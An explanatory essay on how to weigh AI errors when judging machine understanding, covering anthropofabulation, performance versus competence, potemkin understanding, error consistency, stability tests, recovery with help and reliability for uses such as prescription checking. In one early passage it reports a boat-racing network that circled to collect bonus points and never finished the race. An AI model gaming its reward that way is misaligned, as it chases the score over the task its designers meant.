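In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a bias he calls anthropofabulation, measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of what people can do. Some studies, for example, compared children sitting in a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through Plexiglas. Buckner argues that for a fair comparison, researchers should match such circumstances and use data on how people behave instead of how people imagine they think.

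Buckner defends image and game-playing networks, rather than language models, against critics including Marcus. One network trained on a boat-racing game never finished the race because it earned more points by circling to collect bonuses. Critics took such behavior as a sign that these networks don't understand their tasks. Buckner replies that people have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues in Fallout 4 because the game rewards it, and nobody thinks they have misunderstood the game. He claims only that the criticism applies equally to people, not that the networks are humanlike.

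In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone asks whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from some obstacle to showing it. Babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one on a solid surface, so when they drop their favourite toys, the cause may be clumsy hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Firestone says researchers can account for such obstacles by imposing human limits on the machine, imposing the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

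Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to see can make an image network call a cat a dog. When researchers looked for changes that would fool networks whose input passed through a model of the human eye's limits, the altered cat looked like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.

A difference that remains after these adjustments is more convincing. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine image networks performed at or barely above chance on such problems. On one problem, people need about six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million.

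Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make a similar case for language models. They complain that AI researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence but rarely consider that it can fail despite having it. They argue that before concluding that a model lacks an ability, researchers should check whether something else caused the failure, such as an extra demand in the task or too little computation. For instance, some models do badly when asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, yet give the correct sentence the higher probability. The question requires them to judge grammar as well as know it. Millière and Rathkopf also argue that researchers should judge a model's method by how generally it works, not by how closely it resembles ours.

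Marcus and Davis broke these rules when they inferred from a bad continuation that the model lacked an ability, without testing people or ruling out other causes. Alexander made the opposite mistake to the one Buckner describes by comparing GPT-3 with people at their worst, who were asleep, inattentive or five years old, and who mostly faced different questions.

### How much an error counts

Fair conditions matter because the weight of an error depends, as with Iblis's trick questions, on how often it occurs with understanding and without it. Written as a formula, the rule is

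odds of understanding after the error = odds before × P(error | understanding) / P(error | no understanding),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose we start with even odds, and the system gets a question wrong that 30% of those who understand and 60% of those who don't also get wrong. The odds become one to two, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the system understands. Now suppose that the rates are 0.1% and 20%. The odds become one to 200, and the chance of understanding falls to about 0.5%.

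Marcus needed his examples to be like the second case, and Alexander argued in effect that they were like the first. Neither had measured the error rates, which would have required giving the same prompts to adults and to a system that everyone agrees doesn't understand.

The error rate of people who understand may also be the wrong one to use. A machine could understand a scene and still fail because of an obstacle that people don't face, such as receiving text in chunks instead of letters. If such obstacles raised the 0.1% to 10%, the second case would give the same one-in-three chance as the first. Firestone's adjustments matter because they bring the error rate of a machine that understands closer to the rate we can measure in people.

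Right answers have to count as well. With the rates from the first case, each wrong answer halves the odds and each right answer multiplies them by 70/40, or 1.75. If a system starts at even odds and gets three of ten independent questions wrong, the odds become 0.5³ × 1.75⁷, or about 6.3 to one in favour of understanding. Someone who hears only about the three failures would calculate odds of one to eight. A published list of failures can mislead an honest reader this badly even if every item on it is genuine.

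### Equal error rates

The simplest standard is that a machine understands as well as people if it makes no more errors than they do. Alexander's forecast about machines beating a ten-year-old at practical reasoning relies on this standard. Comparing error rates is useful for detecting large gaps in ability and tracking whether a gap is closing.

But a machine and a person with equal scores can make different errors, and the mix of questions can decide who scores higher. On a test with 50 sums and 50 questions about stories, a machine might get all the sums and 20 of the story questions right, while a person gets 20 of the sums and all the story questions right. Both score 70%, and the examiner could put either one ahead by adding more questions of one kind.

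Image-recognition networks had come to recognise objects about as well as people, and many researchers supposed that they did it in a similar way. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues thought the evidence for this was remarkably weak. They asked for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. An accuracy score isn't a severe test of similarity because a network that worked quite differently could also score well.

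Unequal scores can mislead too. Firestone points out that a small child would score badly on a scheme that rates how brainlike a machine's behaviour is, despite having a human brain. So equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for humanlike understanding, and neither man should have put much weight on the 73% and 63%.

### Errors no person would make

Under another standard, a machine fails if it makes mistakes that no person who understood would make. This is closer to Marcus's point about the bathing suit. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) develops this standard most fully, starting from the question of why exams can measure understanding in people.

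Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of it. Only one interpretation is correct, but people's wrong ones are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. If a machine can misunderstand in ways that people don't, it may pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

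Alexander used humanlike errors to excuse a model's failures. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such errors would make its successes meaningful, because a human exam is a valid test only for something that makes the kinds of mistakes humans make.

To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They treated a correct definition as the keystone and then had the models use the concept. They also had models mark their own work, adding two more reasoning models for these tests. They doubled some of the published rates so that 1 would mean no better than guessing, and the last column below reverses the doubling.

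| What the model had to do | Published failure rate | Share actually wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognise whether its own example fits | 0.22 | 11% |
| Mark its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

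In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, gave a word that didn't rhyme when asked to complete such a poem, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. In another, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked its own answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues say such combinations are irreconcilable with any answer a human would give. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't fail in these ways, but didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. A critic on LessWrong objected, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The critic also disliked the doubled figures and halved all of them, although the researchers had doubled only the classification rate among the first three. Even so,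 the critic guessed that people would probably not fail 20–30% of the time.

That guess is reasonable for haikus but less so for the harder items. In one task, the model had to invent a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose the first option with a particular probability. Many economics students who could define that kind of equilibrium would struggle to construct one. Other items depended on opinion. For 560 of the 2,030 classification answers, models had to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a given bias. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the one who disagreed.

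A further complication is that the concepts include rhyme and metre, which depend on sound, while a language model learns them from spelling and from what people write about them. Someone born deaf might also explain rhyme perfectly but misjudge whether two words rhyme. Firestone describes an experiment that similarly put people in a machine's position. Image networks had confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which looked like a mistake no person would make. When he and his colleague Zhenglong Zhou made people choose from the sort of labels the networks had, people tended to pick the same ones as the networks.

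The most persuasive potemkin result is that models contradicted themselves, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's labels. GPT-4o rejected its own examples, or accepted its own counterexamples, about 32% of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time, though it still marked about a third of its answers to related questions inconsistently. These models are now old, and the difference between them suggests that self-contradiction is not a fixed property of language models.

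The study does show that a good definition was poor evidence that those models could use a concept. Also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly improved the evidence only modestly, so the problem was not just that definitions are easy to memorise. Testing the stronger claim, that no person would make these errors, would require giving the tasks to people who can define the concepts.

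### Matching error profiles

A comparison item by item avoids having to guess what people would do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure for this, called error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Two test-takers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Since even unrelated test-takers agree fairly often by chance, the measure subtracts chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

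A κ (kappa) of 0 means that the two agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same items.

If the errors of the five-year-old and GPT-3 were unrelated, both would be right on 0.73 × 0.63, or 46%, of the items and both wrong on 0.27 × 0.37, or 10%, for an expected agreement of 56%. Alexander didn't publish the child's individual answers, so their actual agreement is unknown. If they had agreed on, say, 12 of the 15 items, or 80%, κ would be (0.80 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.55. The same two scores are compatible with anything from about six agreements to fourteen, so κ could be as low as about −0.4 or as high as about 0.85.

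Fifteen items would also be too few. The standard error of that 0.55 is about 0.23, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The problem gets worse as models improve, because items both sides get right reveal little about how either works. Geirhos and colleagues regard the few errors as the most informative items. A model that gets 1% of everyday questions wrong has to answer 10,000 of them to produce 100 errors.

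Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks with different designs made very similar errors to one another, but their errors matched people's little more than chance would predict. In a follow-up the next year, networks trained on far more pictures often matched people better, though a substantial gap remained. This gives some support to Alexander's expectation that scale brings machines closer to us, at least in vision. Lampinen and colleagues' reasoning experiments are the closest equivalent for language models, and they found a real but weak overlap.

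Even a high κ wouldn't prove that two systems think alike. Long, confusing questions are harder for almost anyone, so a careful reader and a crude word-matching program might get the same ones wrong. κ also ignores what the wrong answers were. A child who says she doesn't know where the keys are and a model that puts them in a purse count as agreeing. Researchers can partly correct for these problems by grouping questions by difficulty, comparing the actual wrong answers, and using the κ between two people as the yardstick, since two adults don't make identical mistakes either.

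This is the best of the standards for testing whether errors are humanlike, but it is a poor test of understanding in general, because a machine could understand and still show a different pattern of errors from people.

### Stability under small changes

If someone understands a problem about Oliver's kiwis, changing Oliver to Sophie shouldn't matter. A stability standard tests whether answers change with details that should be irrelevant, which is a natural way to detect pattern matching in Marcus's sense.

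*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the Apple paper that introduced the kiwi problem, tested this. It turned 100 problems from a well-known set of school arithmetic questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Models generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding steps lowered them further. One likely cause is that the models had been trained on the original questions, which had been public for years.

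Some of the variation is noise. A model that always has an 80% chance of answering correctly will still have a standard deviation of up to four points on a test of 100 questions, so scores of 76% and 84% on two versions could come from the same ability. Chance doesn't explain why scores fell overall, but awkward numbers might explain part of it, since people also find 17 × 23 harder than 10 × 20. The researchers didn't give the altered problems to people, so the study doesn't show how much of the fall is peculiar to machines.

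One dispute over letter puzzles did compare models with people. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, since the last letter moves forward two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that a language model could match or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, showed models and people the new order, and gave them the same kind of puzzle. People still did well, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

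Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting places in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly when they couldn't run a program. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, and point out that people have to keep count too but can look back at the printed alphabet. So the failure could come from poor counting instead of poor analogy. Even so, Lewis and Mitchell showed that people's skill carried over to the new alphabet and the models' skill, whatever it consisted of, didn't.

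Stable answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A short program can solve the kiwi problem for any name and any numbers without understanding anything about fruit. People's answers can vary even when they understand, as the Wason puzzle showed, so researchers should count a machine's inconsistency against it only when the same change to a problem doesn't alter people's answers.

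### Recovery with help

People who fall for the question about Moses and the ark notice their mistake when someone mentions Noah. A similar standard for machines would be whether an error disappears when the system gets more time, a neutral prompt to check its answer, or space to write out its working.

One of the clearest examples in Millière and Rathkopf's paper comes from an experimental model called Huginn, whose users can choose how many times it repeats its internal calculation before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", but after more, with no new information, it preferred the right answer, "glow sticks". This is only one question with two possible answers, but in larger tests models also solve more hard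 problems in mathematics and science when they are allowed to write longer reasoning first.

Recovery can also show where a fault lies. Language models that learn in training that one person is another's mother often can't name the child when asked about the mother. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models reverse such facts easily when the facts are in the prompt, so the fault is in how training stores them, not in a failure to grasp that the relation works both ways.

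Help from the examiner can supply the answer. A system that only guesses will get about 50 of 100 two-option questions right. If the examiner tells it which answers were wrong and lets it try again, it will get the rest right too, because only one option is left for each. Retries without a penalty have a milder version of the same problem. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt gets at least one of three attempts right 66% of the time.

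A fair test would therefore use the same follow-up prompt, fixed in advance, after right and wrong answers, and count how many answers change in each direction. A system that has the knowledge should mostly correct its wrong answers and keep its right ones, while one that is only responding to doubt will abandon both. Nobody did this for GPT-3 in 2022. Alexander's reworded question about the keys and Marcus and Davis's hints about grape juice were informal attempts that didn't control for help that gives too much away.

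Used this way, recovery is probably the best of these tests for separating competence from performance, and it is the one Marcus and Alexander most needed. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because a model that fails may still have knowledge that the prompt didn't elicit.

### Right answers

Good answers are ambiguous evidence of understanding too. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever the questioner types, the machine finds a conversation in the table that begins that way and gives the next line. It would pass as an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote the table. If he is right, whether a system understands depends on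 how it produces its answers, not only on how good they are.

Nobody could build Block's machine. For a conversation of 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each word, its table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument is about what understanding is, and leaves open how strongly a right answer counts as evidence of it. Millière and Rathkopf use a smaller table to make the practical point that a system that had only memorised sums couldn't add numbers it hadn't stored. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3 had parameters. A model of GPT-3's size that could add any such pair would need a method for adding.

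Shortcuts are a more realistic worry than tables. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes puzzles that seem to require common sense. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed or, in another version, repaired. A reader works out whether "it" is the tree or the roof by picturing the damage. But a program could choose correctly only because "repaired" often appears near "roof" in ordinary writing.

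*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in a study by Eshuijs and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were favourable, and it did so reliably. But replacing an actor's name with one associated with the opposite verdict often reversed its judgement. The model was relying partly on actors' names, which could not be seen from its score.

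This means Alexander can treat GPT-3's corrected answers about trophies and dry cleaners only as weak evidence until someone varies the questions. Marcus was entitled to doubt the successes only if he had in mind a particular shortcut that a new question could expose, since otherwise no success would ever count.

### Understanding unlike ours

All five of these standards use people as a reference in some way. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute questioned that in a 2023 survey of the debate. They cite a poll in which 480 language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They suggest that there may be several modes of understanding, suited to different problems. People rely on compact concepts and causal explanations, while a large model may succeed by using more statistical relationships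 than any person could hold in mind.

A small neural network can learn a method that is strange but general. Researchers trained one to add numbers as on a clock face, where five hours after ten o'clock is three. It learned to do this by something like rotating points around circles. No child adds that way, but the method works for sums the network had never seen. Millière and Rathkopf mention that, while the network was still learning, answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the general method. This caused errors even though the network could already add.

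The same idea allows another reading of the potemkin results. People who can define a concept can usually also recognise and apply it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* proposes that a model has many partly separate mechanisms, so it can genuinely have one of these abilities and lack another. GPT-4o might then have understood rhyme schemes in some respects and not in others. On this view, there is no single answer to whether it "really" understood, and examiners should test each ability separately.

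This proposal can become an excuse for any failure unless it keeps Millière and Rathkopf's condition that an alien method must still work on new cases to count as competence. Mitchell warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that tests designed for people may not be valid for systems that can memorise far more and exploit shortcuts. Such systems therefore need a wider range of tests than people do, and their results on the usual exams are weaker evidence of competence.

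### Reliability as a separate standard

None of this is enough for someone deciding whether to let a model check prescriptions. She needs to know how often it will fail on the prescriptions it receives, and it makes no difference to the patient whether a missing world model or a misread abbreviation caused the failure. By this standard, Marcus is right that human mistakes don't excuse a machine's. Buckner also allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of deep learning systems than of people, and says he is only addressing what makes a comparison fair.

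Reliability can be tested without a theory of understanding, but the test needs many cases. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 prescriptions, the hospital would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure. Those prescriptions would have to come from the cases the system will actually handle, so four dozen clever prompts from either side would not be enough.

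A humanlike error rate isn't enough for safety either, because copies of a model can fail together. Suppose two pharmacists each miss 1% of dangerous prescriptions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both check every prescription, they will together miss about one dangerous prescription in 10,000. Two copies of a model with the same 1% error rate will miss one in 100 if they both miss the same prescriptions. Unhumanlike errors could even help, because a model that misses different prescriptions from a pharmacist makes a better second checker than one that misses the same ones, provided she doesn't trust it so much that she stops checking for herself.

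Understanding does bear on reliability in cases that nobody thought to test. The hospital's 3,000 prescriptions can't include a drug that doesn't exist yet. Marcus expects a system without a world model to fail on such cases, and a good record on familiar ones is little evidence against him. But the hospital can test his prediction by holding back some new cases, such as prescriptions for drugs approved after the model's training ended, and comparing the model's error rate on those with its rate on the rest.
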